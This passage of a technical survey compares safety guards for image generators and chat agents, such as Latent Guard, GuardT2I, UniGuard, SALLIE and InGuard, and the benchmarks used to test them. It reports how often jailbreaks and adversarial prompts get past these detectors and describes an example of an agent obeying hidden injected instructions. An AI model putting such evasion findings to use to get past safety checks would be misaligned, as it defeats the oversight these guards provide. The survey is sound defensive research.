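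Liu and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.749 with prompts from the same two sources. The threshold can't explain the gap, because AUC doesn't depend on it, but the mix of harms might. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 100 prompts from nearly every I2P category, and its AUC ranged from 0.710 for violence to 0.572 for illegal activity. A picture of an illegal act might not contain anything resembling a listed concept.

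Latent Guard also had a low catch rate in Li and colleagues' tests, described earlier. In three independent tests, it missed about half or more of the unsafe prompts at any false positive rate an operator might accept. Each team was presenting its own detector and had little reason to get the best results from Latent Guard. A blocklist written for I2P's categories might well improve its results, but matching a general-purpose filter would take a large improvement, of 0.10 to 0.22 in AUC.

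### Four rival detectors

GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the text encoder's embedding back into ordinary words. It flags the prompt if the translation contains one of 25 listed words or differs too much from what the user typed. In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues trained the translator on ten million captions without labelling any as safe or unsafe. GuardT2I's average AUC was 0.968 on six sets of harmful prompts, including I2P and the output of four attack programs. At the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful prompts, its false positive rate averaged 19.3%, compared with 27.6% for OpenAI's filter. GuardT2I's rate ranged from 0.35% to 41.7% across the six sets and was 35.0% on I2P.

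The translation also gives the operator a readable reason for each refusal. But rare words can cause translation errors, and GuardT2I wrongly flagged a request for "an image with the words malayalam and kavithakali". When attackers knew how the guard worked, at most 16% of their prompts got past it and produced a harmful picture, or 24% when they searched for twice as long.

AEIOU examines the text encoder's attention heads separately, before the encoder combines their outputs into one embedding. For each head, it finds the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, then averages a new prompt's scores along all these directions. Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 random prompts from their collection and tested it on the rest. It caught 98.3% of the unsafe prompts, with a false positive rate of 0.85% and an AUC of 0.999.

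AEIOU did almost as well after training on ten prompts, five safe and five unsafe. It caught 91.7% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe ones. Five examples can't cover sex, violence, hate and self-harm, so something simpler must separate the two groups. It could be a general signal of harm in the encoder or the difference between COCO captions and everything else.

Another experiment supports the first explanation. The team took 100 explicit prompts, 87 of which produced harmful pictures, and removed the words that AEIOU identified as harmful. Only five of the shortened prompts produced harmful pictures. AEIOU can therefore find harmful words, at least in explicit prompts, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would flag harmless prompts written in the style of I2P.

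Attackers who had a copy of the text encoder and knew about AEIOU got harmful pictures from 28% of their target prompts, compared with 75% without the guard. Adding 25 successful attacks to the training data lowered the rate to 6%.

SafeGuider uses a small network to check CLIP's summary embedding of the prompt. If the network classifies the prompt as unsafe, SafeGuider removes words until the embedding passes the check, while trying to keep the rest of the meaning. The network wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless captions. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this editing removed 82% to 93% of the nudity that a detector had found in the original pictures, depending on the dataset. In their timing test, SafeGuider added about 12 seconds per prompt on average to the 65 seconds needed to generate the picture. A false alarm does less harm in this system than in one that refuses, because the user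 still gets a picture.

In-generation detection lets the diffusion model begin denoising, then examines the noise the model predicts at an early step. A five-layer network classifies this prediction as safe or unsafe, so the system can stop before finishing a harmful picture. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained the network on 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 from COCO, then tested it on the two sets they had used for Latent Guard. Its average AUC was 0.968. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unsafe prompts, its false positive rate was 26.1% on the set of ordinary prompts and 7.4% on the set with adversarial prompts.

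The detector normally uses step 5 of 50. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 91.0% at step 5, 80.8% at step 15 and 90.3% at step 50. If the network relied only on harmful content in the emerging picture, its accuracy should improve more steadily. It may partly recognise how prompts from the two sources affect the earliest steps, which would be of little use on other traffic.

### Why figures from different papers can't be ranked

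All four teams tested GuardT2I, so comparing its results shows how much they depend on the test. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts it caught and its false positive rate.

| Test by the team behind | Unsafe prompts caught | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GuardT2I | 95% (fixed) | 19.3% |
| AEIOU | 71.0% | 7.8% |
| SafeGuider, with COCO captions | 66% to 99% | 47.7% |
| SafeGuider, with Conceptual Captions | 66% to 99% | 72.8% |
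| In-generation detection | 95% (fixed) | 36.0% |

The false positive rate for the same guard ranges from 7.8% to 72.8%. Wang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used COCO captions as safe prompts, but one team found a rate six times the other's. Wang and colleagues removed captions with sensitive words, but such words are rare in descriptions of everyday photographs, so the thresholds are a more likely cause of the difference. Wang and colleagues say they chose theirs to maximise F1 on their own training prompts.

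False positive rates from different papers are hard to compare, even at the same share of unsafe prompts caught. When GuardT2I catches 95% of unsafe prompts from I2P, its false positive rate is 35.0% in the *GuardT2I* paper and 56.9% in tests by Yang, Shi and colleagues. The 19.3% in the *GuardT2I* paper is close to the 16.8% average for in-generation detection, but when Yang, Shi and colleagues tested both on the same prompts, GuardT2I's rate was more than twice as high. That test favoured in-generation detection, however, because it was the only one of the two trained on I2P and COCO.

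The ranking within one test can also depend on the metric. In Wang and colleagues' test, GuardT2I ranked prompts better overall, with an AUC of 0.916 compared with 0.862 for OpenAI's filter. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, GuardT2I caught only 34.9% of the unsafe prompts, while OpenAI's filter caught 49.7%. On this evidence, OpenAI's filter is the better choice for an operator who can't tolerate many false alarms.

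Accuracy can exaggerate a lead in the same way. Yang, Shi and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy for in-generation detection and 58.5% for GuardT2I, but the AUCs were much closer, at 0.968 and 0.920. Most of the 34-point accuracy gap therefore probably comes from a threshold that didn't suit GuardT2I in this test.

The definition of a successful attack also varies between papers. Qi and colleagues count an attack on a prompt filter as successful if the filter lets the prompt through, but an attack on a retrained generator as successful only if a detector finds harmful content in the picture. This puts filters at a disadvantage, because many prompts labelled unsafe produce harmless pictures. In Liu and colleagues' tests, only 36.5% of the pictures generated from I2P prompts triggered a detector. If those detectors were right, a guard that perfectly predicted harmful pictures would let through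 nearly two thirds of the I2P prompts and score poorly on a benchmark that counts them all as unsafe.

Even the measured speed of the same guard varies between papers. Wang and colleagues measured 168 milliseconds per prompt for Latent Guard, whereas its developers measured about 1 millisecond, excluding text encoding. Encoding one short prompt is unlikely to explain the difference.

### What a fair shared test would hold fixed

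Some recent papers use more of the same test for each system. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* scores every defence by the pictures that get through. It generates two pictures per prompt and has a vision-language model check them against a description of the harmful content. Its prompts are also more reliably harmful than I2P's, since 74% to 98% of them, depending on the category, produced at least one risky picture with Stable Diffusion 1.4. *GuardPaint* (2026), which describes a system that repaints harmful parts of a picture during generation, uses the attack prompts and scoring scripts from JailBreakDiffBench. It takes rival systems' results directly from that benchmark, which is reasonable only if the generator and its settings match.

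A guard with a low attack success rate can still raise false alarms. *InGuard* therefore reports how often each system prevents harm and how often it disturbs harmless requests, measuring both on the same 10,000 prompts.

A fair comparison of Latent Guard with its rivals would combine these ideas and hold the following fixed:

1. Every guard would protect the same generator, with the same settings and random seeds. Teams would retrain any guard that depends on a particular text encoder.
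2. The harmful and harmless prompts would come from the same source, such as real requests to an image service, and would include borderline cases. No guard could train on prompts from that source.
3. All guards would follow one written policy. Latent Guard's operator would turn it into a blocklist, and a language model would receive it as instructions, before either team saw the test prompts.
4. People would label both the prompt and the picture, since a harmful request can fail to produce a harmful picture.
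5. Each team would set its threshold on the same separate collection of harmless prompts, to give false positive rates of 1% and 5%. The test would then report the share of harmful prompts caught and the false positive rate on new prompts.
6. Attackers would get equal time and equal knowledge of each guard. Reusing strings made against CLIP would favour some guards over others.

The test would need many harmless prompts. With 647, as in Yang, Shi and colleagues' first test, a guard with an actual false positive rate of 1% would flag about six or seven, and its measured rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.9%. With 10,000 prompts, the likely range is 0.8% to 1.2%.

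To test generalisation, the teams would then run every guard on prompts from a second source without changing any threshold.

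## Contrastive guards for chat models and agents

An agent can cause harm even when the user's request is innocent. *ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads hidden instructions, skips a verification step and posts an unverified summary to Discord. The harm appears only in the log of the agent's actions, where a guard trained on prompts may not recognise it.

Pham and colleagues designed UniGuard to address this problem with contrastive learning. Its loss pulls together different versions of one case, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log, whereas Latent Guard's loss pulls a prompt towards the name of a harm. UniGuard is a separate guard model that reads text, so it can check a closed model but can't save computation by reusing that model's embeddings.

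### One case in several forms

Pham and colleagues selected 1,000 cases from four public datasets of chat prompts and responses. To choose them, they had a language model score candidates for clarity and difficulty, and sampled across the range of scores. An uncensored version of the language model GLM-4.7-Flash then wrote variants of each case.

| Form | Number | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
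| User prompt | 1,000 | 53 |
| Assistant's response | 496 | 130 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 275 |
| Log of one agent | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Log of several agents | 1,994 | 1,042 |

(Another table in the paper counts 2,000 conversations.) The prompts and responses come straight from the public datasets, so the training data isn't entirely synthetic, although the paper describes it that way.

Under the instructions, each log should have 6 to 12 tools and 6 to 12 events, with realistic flaws such as out-of-date records and conflicting fields. It must not contain words like "unsafe" that would give away the label. The label must depend on what the agent does, so a risky request doesn't make a log unsafe if the agent handles it properly. About half of the logs are unsafe. In one, a reviewing agent ignores a privacy flag and data leaks. The reviewer in a safe log should catch such a problem.

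Two versions of "the same case" can describe quite different events, because the language model is instructed to write a new case that keeps the label, the type of failure and the difficulty without reusing the original wording. Two logs from different cases may also describe the same failure, since 246 of the single-agent logs involve a leak of protected information. The contrastive loss still pushes such logs apart. Latent Guard has the same problem with "murder" and "murderer".

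### UniGuard's architecture and three losses

UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a public guard for prompts and responses. The model produces a vector h for each token, and an attention layer combines them into one:

weight of token t = exp(w · hₜ) / Σᵣ exp(w · hᵣ)

The vector w is the same for every input, so each input has a single embedding rather than one per concept as in Latent Guard. A linear classifier turns this embedding into a probability that the input is unsafe. A second small network turns the embedding into a list of 256 numbers that only the contrastive loss uses.

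Training adjusts the whole model to reduce a sum of three losses:

total = classification loss + 0.3 × contrastive loss + calibration loss

The classification loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the safe and unsafe labels. The contrastive loss is the supervised contrastive loss from Khosla and colleagues. For each input, the positives are the other versions of the same case that share its label. Everything else in the batch is a negative, including versions of the same case with the opposite label.

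Those opposite versions could serve as hard negatives, as "a man gets kissed" does for "murder", but they probably rarely appear in the same batch. A batch has 16 groups, each with two versions that share a case and a label. If training draws the groups at random from roughly 1,800, about one batch in 15 contains both a safe and an unsafe group from the same case. Deliberately placing them in the same batch would be an easy experiment.

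The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence in its verdict, c, with a measure of its reliability, r. This measure is the average probability the guard assigns to the correct label on the other versions of the same case that share that label.

calibration loss = 0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If the guard is 95% confident about one version but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% on the other, the loss is 0.2 × 0.30², or 0.018. Swapping the two figures reduces it to 0.009. The loss weights overconfidence twice as heavily because Pham and colleagues consider it the more harmful error.

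When the guard gets one version right and the other wrong, with 90% confidence in both verdicts, the formula oddly lowers confidence in the right verdict. For that verdict, c is 0.9 but r is only 0.1, so the calibration loss is 0.11. For the wrong verdict, c and r are both 0.9, so the calibration loss is zero and only the classification loss corrects the mistake.

### Results beside larger guards

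Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks whose formats differ from its training data:

- ATBench has 1,000 agent logs, which average nine turns and nearly 4,000 tokens. In some of them, a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. People checked every label.
- PolicyGuardBench, from Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, pairs the logs of web-browsing agents with written rules, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. A language model did most of the labelling, and people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with 89.8% of the labels.
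- DynaBench, from Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, has 543 test dialogues between users and chatbots. Each comes with a policy of up to 91 rules, which can cover business matters such as refunds as well as safety.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. AgentDoG, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard are specialist guards for agent logs, rule violations and custom policies. The first row is the score a guard would get by flagging every input, calculated from the share of unsafe items in each full benchmark.

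| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagging everything | 66.4 | 59.5 | – |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, UniGuard's starting point | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

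UniGuard's average F1 is 45.1 points higher than that of Qwen3Guard, the model it started from. On ATBench, Qwen3Guard scored 9.8 because it flagged very few of the unsafe logs, and UniGuard scored 56.6 points higher. A guard that flags every log would do as well as UniGuard there, so the F1 doesn't show whether UniGuard can separate safe logs from unsafe ones or just flags everything.

The ATBench paper shows how misleading F1 can be here. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, had an F1 of 61.9 but an accuracy of 45.3%, which is worse than guessing. Pham and colleagues report neither accuracy nor AUC for UniGuard, and either would help determine what it learned.

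UniGuard's near tie with GPT-5.2 on ATBench also depends on the test set-up. Li and colleagues measured F1 scores of 71.8 for GPT-5.2 and 76.7 for the newer GPT-5.4. Pham and colleagues' score for GPT-5.2 was five points lower than Li's.

The other two benchmarks give better evidence. On PolicyGuardBench, UniGuard scores about five points higher than flagging everything would, but far below GPT-5.2 and PolicyGuard, which was trained on other examples from the same benchmark. On DynaBench, UniGuard comes within two points of GPT-5.2 and within one of DynaGuard, which was trained on 40,000 DynaBench examples and another 40,000 from other safety datasets. If half the DynaBench dialogues break their policy, flagging everything would score 66.7, so UniGuard's 74.9 probably reflects an ability to detect violations.

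ATBench also resembles UniGuard's training data more than its format suggests. The instructions for UniGuard's training logs require a risk source, a failure mode and a real-world harm, the same three labels that ATBench uses, and both projects list 14 failure modes. Pham and colleagues call ATBench new only in format, and don't claim that UniGuard can handle new safety domains, tools or policies, or multi-agent failures that its training data doesn't cover. They also warn that synthetic logs may be simpler than real ones.

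UniGuard learned the new formats with little loss in performance on the old ones. In eight tests on ordinary prompts and responses, its F1 stayed within about one point of the original model's.

### How much the contrastive loss adds

Pham and colleagues retrained UniGuard without the contrastive loss, without the calibration loss, and without both. The table averages F1 over the three benchmarks.

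| | With contrastive loss | Without it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With calibration loss | 68.7 | 48.2 | 20.5 |
| Without calibration loss | 69.2 | 55.7 | 13.5 |

The paper attributes the 20.5-point drop to removing contrastive learning. Removing it lowers the score by only 13.5 points when neither version has the calibration loss, so the other seven points come from an interaction between the two losses. Adding the calibration loss lowers the score by half a point when the contrastive loss is present and by 7.5 points when it is absent. Most of this drop occurs on PolicyGuardBench, where F1 falls from 55.0 to 37.6.

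A likely reason is that, without the contrastive loss, the guard more often gives different verdicts on versions of the same case. The calibration loss then lowers the guard's confidence in many correct verdicts, and some may flip. With the contrastive loss, the verdicts are more consistent, so the calibration loss has less to correct. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but 13.5 points is the better estimate of what the contrastive loss adds on its own.

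Even that figure may partly reflect how readily each version flags inputs. Without either loss, UniGuard scored 46.7 on ATBench, far below the 66.4 it would have scored by flagging everything, so it must have missed many unsafe logs. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the difference. Comparing the AUC of the four versions would distinguish better ranking from a greater tendency to flag.

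The team also tried other ways to use the matched versions. Their formulas for these alternatives leave out the calibration loss, so the fairest comparison is with the contrastive version without it.

| Added to the classification loss | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
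| Triplet loss | 68.9 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
| Consistency loss | 66.4 | 64.4 | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| Prototype for each case | 62.2 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| Prototype for each label | 49.0 | 46.0 | 53.8 | 49.6 |

The consistency loss is the most informative of these. It only trains the guard to give all versions of a case the same probabilities, without comparing embeddings or pushing different cases apart, yet it comes within a point of the contrastive loss. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having matched versions and requiring agreement between them, and a contrastive loss is only one way to require it. ATBench and DynaBench are also small enough that gaps of one or two points may be noise.

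One prototype per label did worse than adding nothing, which Pham and colleagues attribute to the variety of unsafe cases.

Agent logs were the most valuable part of the training data. Removing the single-agent logs lowered average F1 by 3.2 points, and removing the multi-agent logs lowered it by 2.0. Removing the prompts, responses or conversations lowered it by no more than 0.3, as expected, since the original model could already handle prompts and responses. But single-agent logs are also nearly half of all the examples. Removing an equal number of examples each time would show whether the form or the amount matters more.

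Adding examples based on PolicyGuardBench's training policies raised UniGuard's F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but raised the other two scores by less than half a point. Starting from a model with four or eight billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion improved the average by only half a point.

### Calibration and sending doubtful cases to review

The calibration loss lowered UniGuard's average calibration error from 30.0 points to 7.9. The best alternative, a separate small network that learns how far to soften the guard's probabilities, lowered it to 10.2. Temperature scaling, the standard method of dividing all the classifier's scores by one number, lowered it only to 18.5.

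A guard can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. A guard that guesses and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test. Without the contrastive loss, UniGuard had a calibration error of 8.9 on PolicyGuardBench, slightly lower than the full version's, but an F1 of only 37.6.

To test whether the confidence scores were useful, Pham and colleagues let the guard decide only when its confidence was above a threshold. They chose the threshold on development data so that the guard would handle at least 80% of cases, then used the same threshold on the three benchmarks.

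| Benchmark | Cases decided, with calibration loss | F1 on them | Cases decided, without it | F1 on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATBench | 73% | 75.0 | 34% | 87.5 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 67.2 | 42% | 79.9 |
| DynaBench | 76% | 82.3 | 41% | 85.4 |

With the calibration loss, the share of cases decided stayed fairly close to the target, which makes staffing easier to plan. For 1,000 agent logs like those in ATBench, the operator would have to review about 267, compared with 659 for the other version.

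The uncalibrated version had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided fewer cases, probably easier ones, so the experiment doesn't show which version makes fewer mistakes for the same number of decisions. Setting both versions to decide the same share of each benchmark would give a fair comparison. On PolicyGuardBench, sending the least confident 22% of cases to review raised the calibrated version's F1 by only 2.4 points, so its confidence scores may not identify mistakes very well there.

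### Comparing inputs with benign and malicious examples

A guard that uses the chat model's own internal states doesn't need a second large model. Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which Hua and colleagues presented at the ACL 2026 conference, is a guard of this kind for models that accept images and text. It is designed to detect jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get past a model's safety training.

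Some earlier detectors learn only from benign examples and flag anything far from them. These one-class detectors don't need examples of attacks, but they can't distinguish attacks from unfamiliar harmless inputs, because both are far from the benign examples.

RCS also measures how far an input lies from malicious examples. It first trains a small projection that maps the model's internal vector at a chosen layer to a new vector, so that benign and malicious inputs are easier to separate. One version of RCS then measures the distance to the nearest examples of each kind. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each group spreads in each direction. The table uses invented distances to compare a one-class detector, which flags an input if its distance from the benign examples is above 0.5, with a contrastive detector, which flags an input if it is closer to the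 malicious examples than to the benign ones.

| Input | Distance from benign | Distance from malicious | One-class detector | Contrastive detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday question about a photo | 0.2 | 1.1 | allow | allow |
| Harmless question about an unfamiliar type of chart | 0.9 | 1.3 | flag | allow |
| Jailbreak written inside a picture | 0.9 | 0.3 | flag | flag |

This works only if new attacks resemble the known ones more than they resemble benign inputs. If an input is far from both groups, its classification depends on a small difference between two large distances, as in JDPI.

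### The comparison in SALLIE

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), at the software company Intuit, compared RCS with their own detector, *SALLIE*. At each layer, SALLIE takes the last token's internal vector and finds the most similar vectors in a stored set of labelled examples. If four of the five nearest are malicious, that layer's score is 0.8. SALLIE averages the scores over a range of layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. It uses no contrastive loss or trained projection.

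Azov and colleagues tested both detectors on the internal states of three small open models, using the same stored examples and test inputs. The malicious inputs were jailbreaks and prompt injections, which try to override an application's instructions. For each detector, the team chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs. The RCS figures are for its nearest-neighbour version, averaged over three training runs.

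| Model | Detector | F1 | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate, text | False positive rate, pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5 | RCS | 0.91 | 87.1% | 32% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 0.87 | 87.5% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 | RCS | 0.81 | 80% | 4% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 | SALLIE | 0.84 | 85% | 6% | 0% |
| SmolVLM2 | RCS | 0.18 | 54% | 7% | 1% |
| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 0.52 | 68% | 0.2% | 0% |

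Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on malicious inputs and its accuracy on benign inputs. On Phi-3.5, RCS had the higher F1 even though it wrongly flagged 32% of benign texts. About 60% of the test inputs are malicious, so frequent flagging raises F1, as it does on ATBench.

The ranking on Phi-3.5 could easily be reversed in real traffic. RCS caught 83% of the text jailbreaks and SALLIE 61%. But if 1% of texts were jailbreaks and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the texts RCS flagged would be real attacks, compared with 55% for SALLIE. An operator who needs to catch nearly every jailbreak might still prefer RCS as a first pass before a stronger check.

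These results also show that using malicious examples doesn't by itself prevent over-rejection. RCS's false positive rate on text reached 32%, against a limit of 0.1%, because the benign test inputs differed from the validation inputs. SALLIE had the same problem with pictures on Phi-3.5, where its false positive rate was 11%. A different threshold, with settings shared across models, reduced that rate to zero and raised F1 on pictures from 0.96 to 0.99.

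Azov and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and RCS's results varied considerably between training runs. Still, the matched data and threshold rule make this a fairer test than most. It suggests a simple search for similar examples can compete with a trained contrastive projection, at least on small models.

Neither detector is reliable across all attacks. With Gemma 3, SALLIE missed 1% of the attacks in one set of visual prompt injections and all 140 in another. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge without special training, had an F1 of 0.93 and almost no false positives. SALLIE has the advantage of needing no generated text or outside service. It took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to process a 1,000-token text, depending on the model.

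### Contrastive losses that change the chat model

UniGuard, RCS and SALLIE produce a score and leave the chat model unchanged. Other methods use a contrastive loss to change the chat model's internal states so that it stops giving harmful answers. These methods produce no separate score for an operator to log or adjust, and their mistakes appear as needless refusals or garbled answers.

In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3 8B with a triplet loss. For harmful exchanges, the loss moves the model's internal vectors away from their original positions and towards a common average. For benign exchanges, it keeps the vectors near their original positions and away from the harmful average. One version also trains an attack module that alters the internal vectors to draw out harmful answers, so the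 model trains on harder examples.

The team tested the model on 80 harmful requests, using an attack that optimises the prompt. The attack succeeded on 52.5% of them with the original model, 13.75% with an earlier method called circuit breakers, and none with the triplet loss. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 75.4% to 74.3%.

Attacks on the embeddings were harder to stop. Against the version trained with the attack module, one automatic judge counted 76% of these attacks as successful and another counted 5%. Simko and colleagues explain that the first judge tends to flag answers with a harmful-sounding opening, even if the rest is nonsense. They also warn that the model may become incoherent if it misclassifies a benign request as harmful.

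Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *SafeInt* that chat models refuse plainly harmful requests but answer some of the same requests when they are written as jailbreaks. The two forms also produce different internal vectors, so they trained a small transformation at layer 12. Its contrastive loss moves the vector of a jailbreak towards those of plainly harmful requests, which the model already refuses, and away from those of safe requests. Another loss keeps the vectors of ordinary requests almost unchanged.

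Wu and colleagues trained SafeInt on jailbreaks from one attack program. On the chat model Vicuna, it reduced that program's success rate from 90% to 0%, and the rates of two other programs from 82% to 2% and from 84% to 8%. Each rate comes from only 50 requests. The method depends on the model's existing refusals, so it offers little protection against a harmful request that the model would answer without a jailbreak.

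## Running the guard alongside other safeguards

A prompt guard misses some harmful requests at any threshold users would tolerate, so operators normally combine it with later checks. These catch some of what the guard misses, but they also add false alarms, delays and parts to maintain.

### Four layers around one image generator

Liu and colleagues recommend that a commercial image service use a word blocklist, then Latent Guard, then guided generation, and finally a filter on the finished image. They leave out a language-model judge because they don't assume the operator can afford one.

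| Layer | What it can catch | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word blocklist | Prompts that contain a listed word, including some that Latent Guard misses | Synonyms, misspellings and adversarial strings |
| Latent Guard | Rewordings of listed concepts and many adversarial strings | Harms that no listed concept covers |
| Guided generation | Harmful content that begins to form although the prompt passed both checks | Content that the guidance is too weak to suppress |
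| Image filter | Harmful content visible in the finished picture | Kinds of content that the filter doesn't cover |

For guided generation, *InGuard* suggests Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers denoising away from unsafe content instead of refusing the request, but notes that this can also disturb harmless pictures. The choice of image filter matters too, because the one built into Stable Diffusion flags sexual content and isn't designed to stop a picture of a murder.

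If two layers each miss 20% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4% of harmful prompts but flag 9.75% of harmless ones. In practice, the blocklist and Latent Guard will often share a concept list, so a harm missing from the list gets past both. The last two layers don't use the list, so they are the main protection against harms missing from it. Liu and colleagues don't report a test of all four layers together, so the combined error rates are unknown.

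They also advise operators to generate new training prompts before deployment, because attackers can study the public data and weights. A retrained layer has different weights, so it should catch some harmful prompts that the public version misses. But an attacker can train a similar layer using the published method, and prompts that fool that layer may also fool the operator's. The advice is still sensible, because training takes only half an hour and the operator can match the new prompts to its own users' style.

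### How InGuard routes a request

InGuard has a different set of layers. The grades from its prompt classifier, which run from 0 to 5 for pornography and gore, determine one of three routes:

- Refuse the prompt if its pornography or gore grade reaches the refusal threshold for that image model.
- Alter the embeddings if the prompt is below that threshold but has a pornography grade of at least 3, a gore grade of at least 2, or a protected character.
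- Leave all other prompts unchanged.

Every request that isn't refused then goes through a second check partway through denoising.

The refusal threshold for pornography is 5 on all five image models. For gore it is 5 on Z-Image-Turbo, 4 on HunyuanImage-2.1 and FLUX.2-klein, and 2 on Qwen-Image-2512 and InternVL-U. InGuard therefore refuses every prompt it flags for gore on the last two models. Since grade 3 on this scale covers a merely dark atmosphere, some of these refusals will seem excessive to users.

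### Removing a concept from the embeddings

SAGE, the method that alters risky prompts, needs no training. It uses 34 concepts in English and Chinese, such as "corpse" and "torture", and selects the groups that match the prompt's grades. It then removes the part of an embedding that points in the direction of those concepts. In the two-coordinate example from the start of this report, "murder" was (3, 4) and "a man gets murdered" was (4, 3). Removing the murder direction from the prompt leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with "murder".

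Doing this to every word at full strength would damage the rest of the request, so SAGE estimates which words carry the harm. It replaces one word at a time, encodes the prompt again, and measures how much of the new embedding lies outside the concept directions. It then divides this length by the average for the other words:

ratio = length after replacing this word / average length after replacing each other word

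A high ratio suggests that the word was contributing to the harm. The share of the word's embedding that SAGE replaces with a cleaned version is:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ratio − 1 − α) / T))

Here α sets the threshold for each model and kind of harm, and T controls how gradual the change is. T can differ above and below the threshold.

If the length is 1.08 after replacing "murdered" and 0.90 after replacing any other word, the ratio is 1.20 for "murdered" and 0.94 for the others. With α = 0 and T = 0.05, SAGE then replaces 98% of the embedding of "murdered", but also 22% of the embedding of each harmless word.

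*InGuard* compares SAGE with SAFREE, an earlier method that either alters a word fully or leaves it alone. For flagged prompts that originally produced unsafe pictures, the table shows how often each method made the picture safe.

| Image model | SAFREE | SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% |
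| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% |

SAGE also altered fewer harmless pictures on every model. But it left about a third of the unsafe pictures unsafe on its best model and 70% on HunyuanImage, so it needs a later check. The success rate also doesn't measure whether the picture was useful, because it counts safe pictures of something the user didn't ask for. The classifier picks only one protected character per prompt, so if a prompt asks for Elsa and SpongeBob together, SAGE removes at most one of them.

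### Checking a half-finished picture

The five image models learn to move from noise to a picture along a straight line. At a fraction t of the way, the current state is t × picture + (1 − t) × noise, and the model predicts the direction v = picture − noise. InGuard uses this prediction to estimate the finished picture early:

estimated picture = current state + (1 − t) × v

If one value starts at 2 in the noise and should end at 10, it is 6 at the halfway point and v is 8. The estimate is 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. In practice, the model's predictions are imperfect, so the estimates are only approximate. In one example, though, the estimate showed a recognisable scene after three or four of nine steps, while the current state still looked noisy.

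The detector is an image-recognition network with 88.6 million parameters, adapted to the compressed images the generator works with. Each labelled training example requires generating a picture, which takes 5 to 28 seconds, so the team first trained the network on compressed photographs, which take 0.1 to 0.4 seconds each. On Z-Image-Turbo, the network then performed as well with 5,000 labelled examples as it would have with 20,000 without this first stage.

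The table shows how many steps InGuard skips when the detector stops a request, and how much lower the detector's average F1 is than that of a filter on finished images.

| Image model | Steps skipped | F1 below image filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5 of 9 (55.6%) | 0.26 points |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.83 points |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.90 points |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.38 points |
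| InternVL-U | 11 of 20 (55%) | 1.71 points |

The loss in accuracy is small, but so is the saving on ordinary traffic. If the detector stops 1% of requests, the service saves only about 0.5% of its denoising steps, and the extra check adds computation to every request that reaches the detector. The step counts also leave out the repeated text encoding in SAGE, so they don't show that the whole system is faster.

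Other detectors use different signals from the same stage. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a simple linear decoder to turn early states into rough images, then classifies those images. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li and colleagues compare the generator's internal activity with and without the prompt, both of which many generators already compute at each step.

### InGuard against an external guardrail

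The external guardrail in *InGuard* consists of the mE5 text classifier and a filter on finished images. Safety rate is the share of all requests that a system blocks or answers with a safe image. Benign disturbance is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or noticeably alters.

| Image model | Safety, no guard | Safety, external | Safety, InGuard | Disturbance, external | Disturbance, InGuard |
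| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
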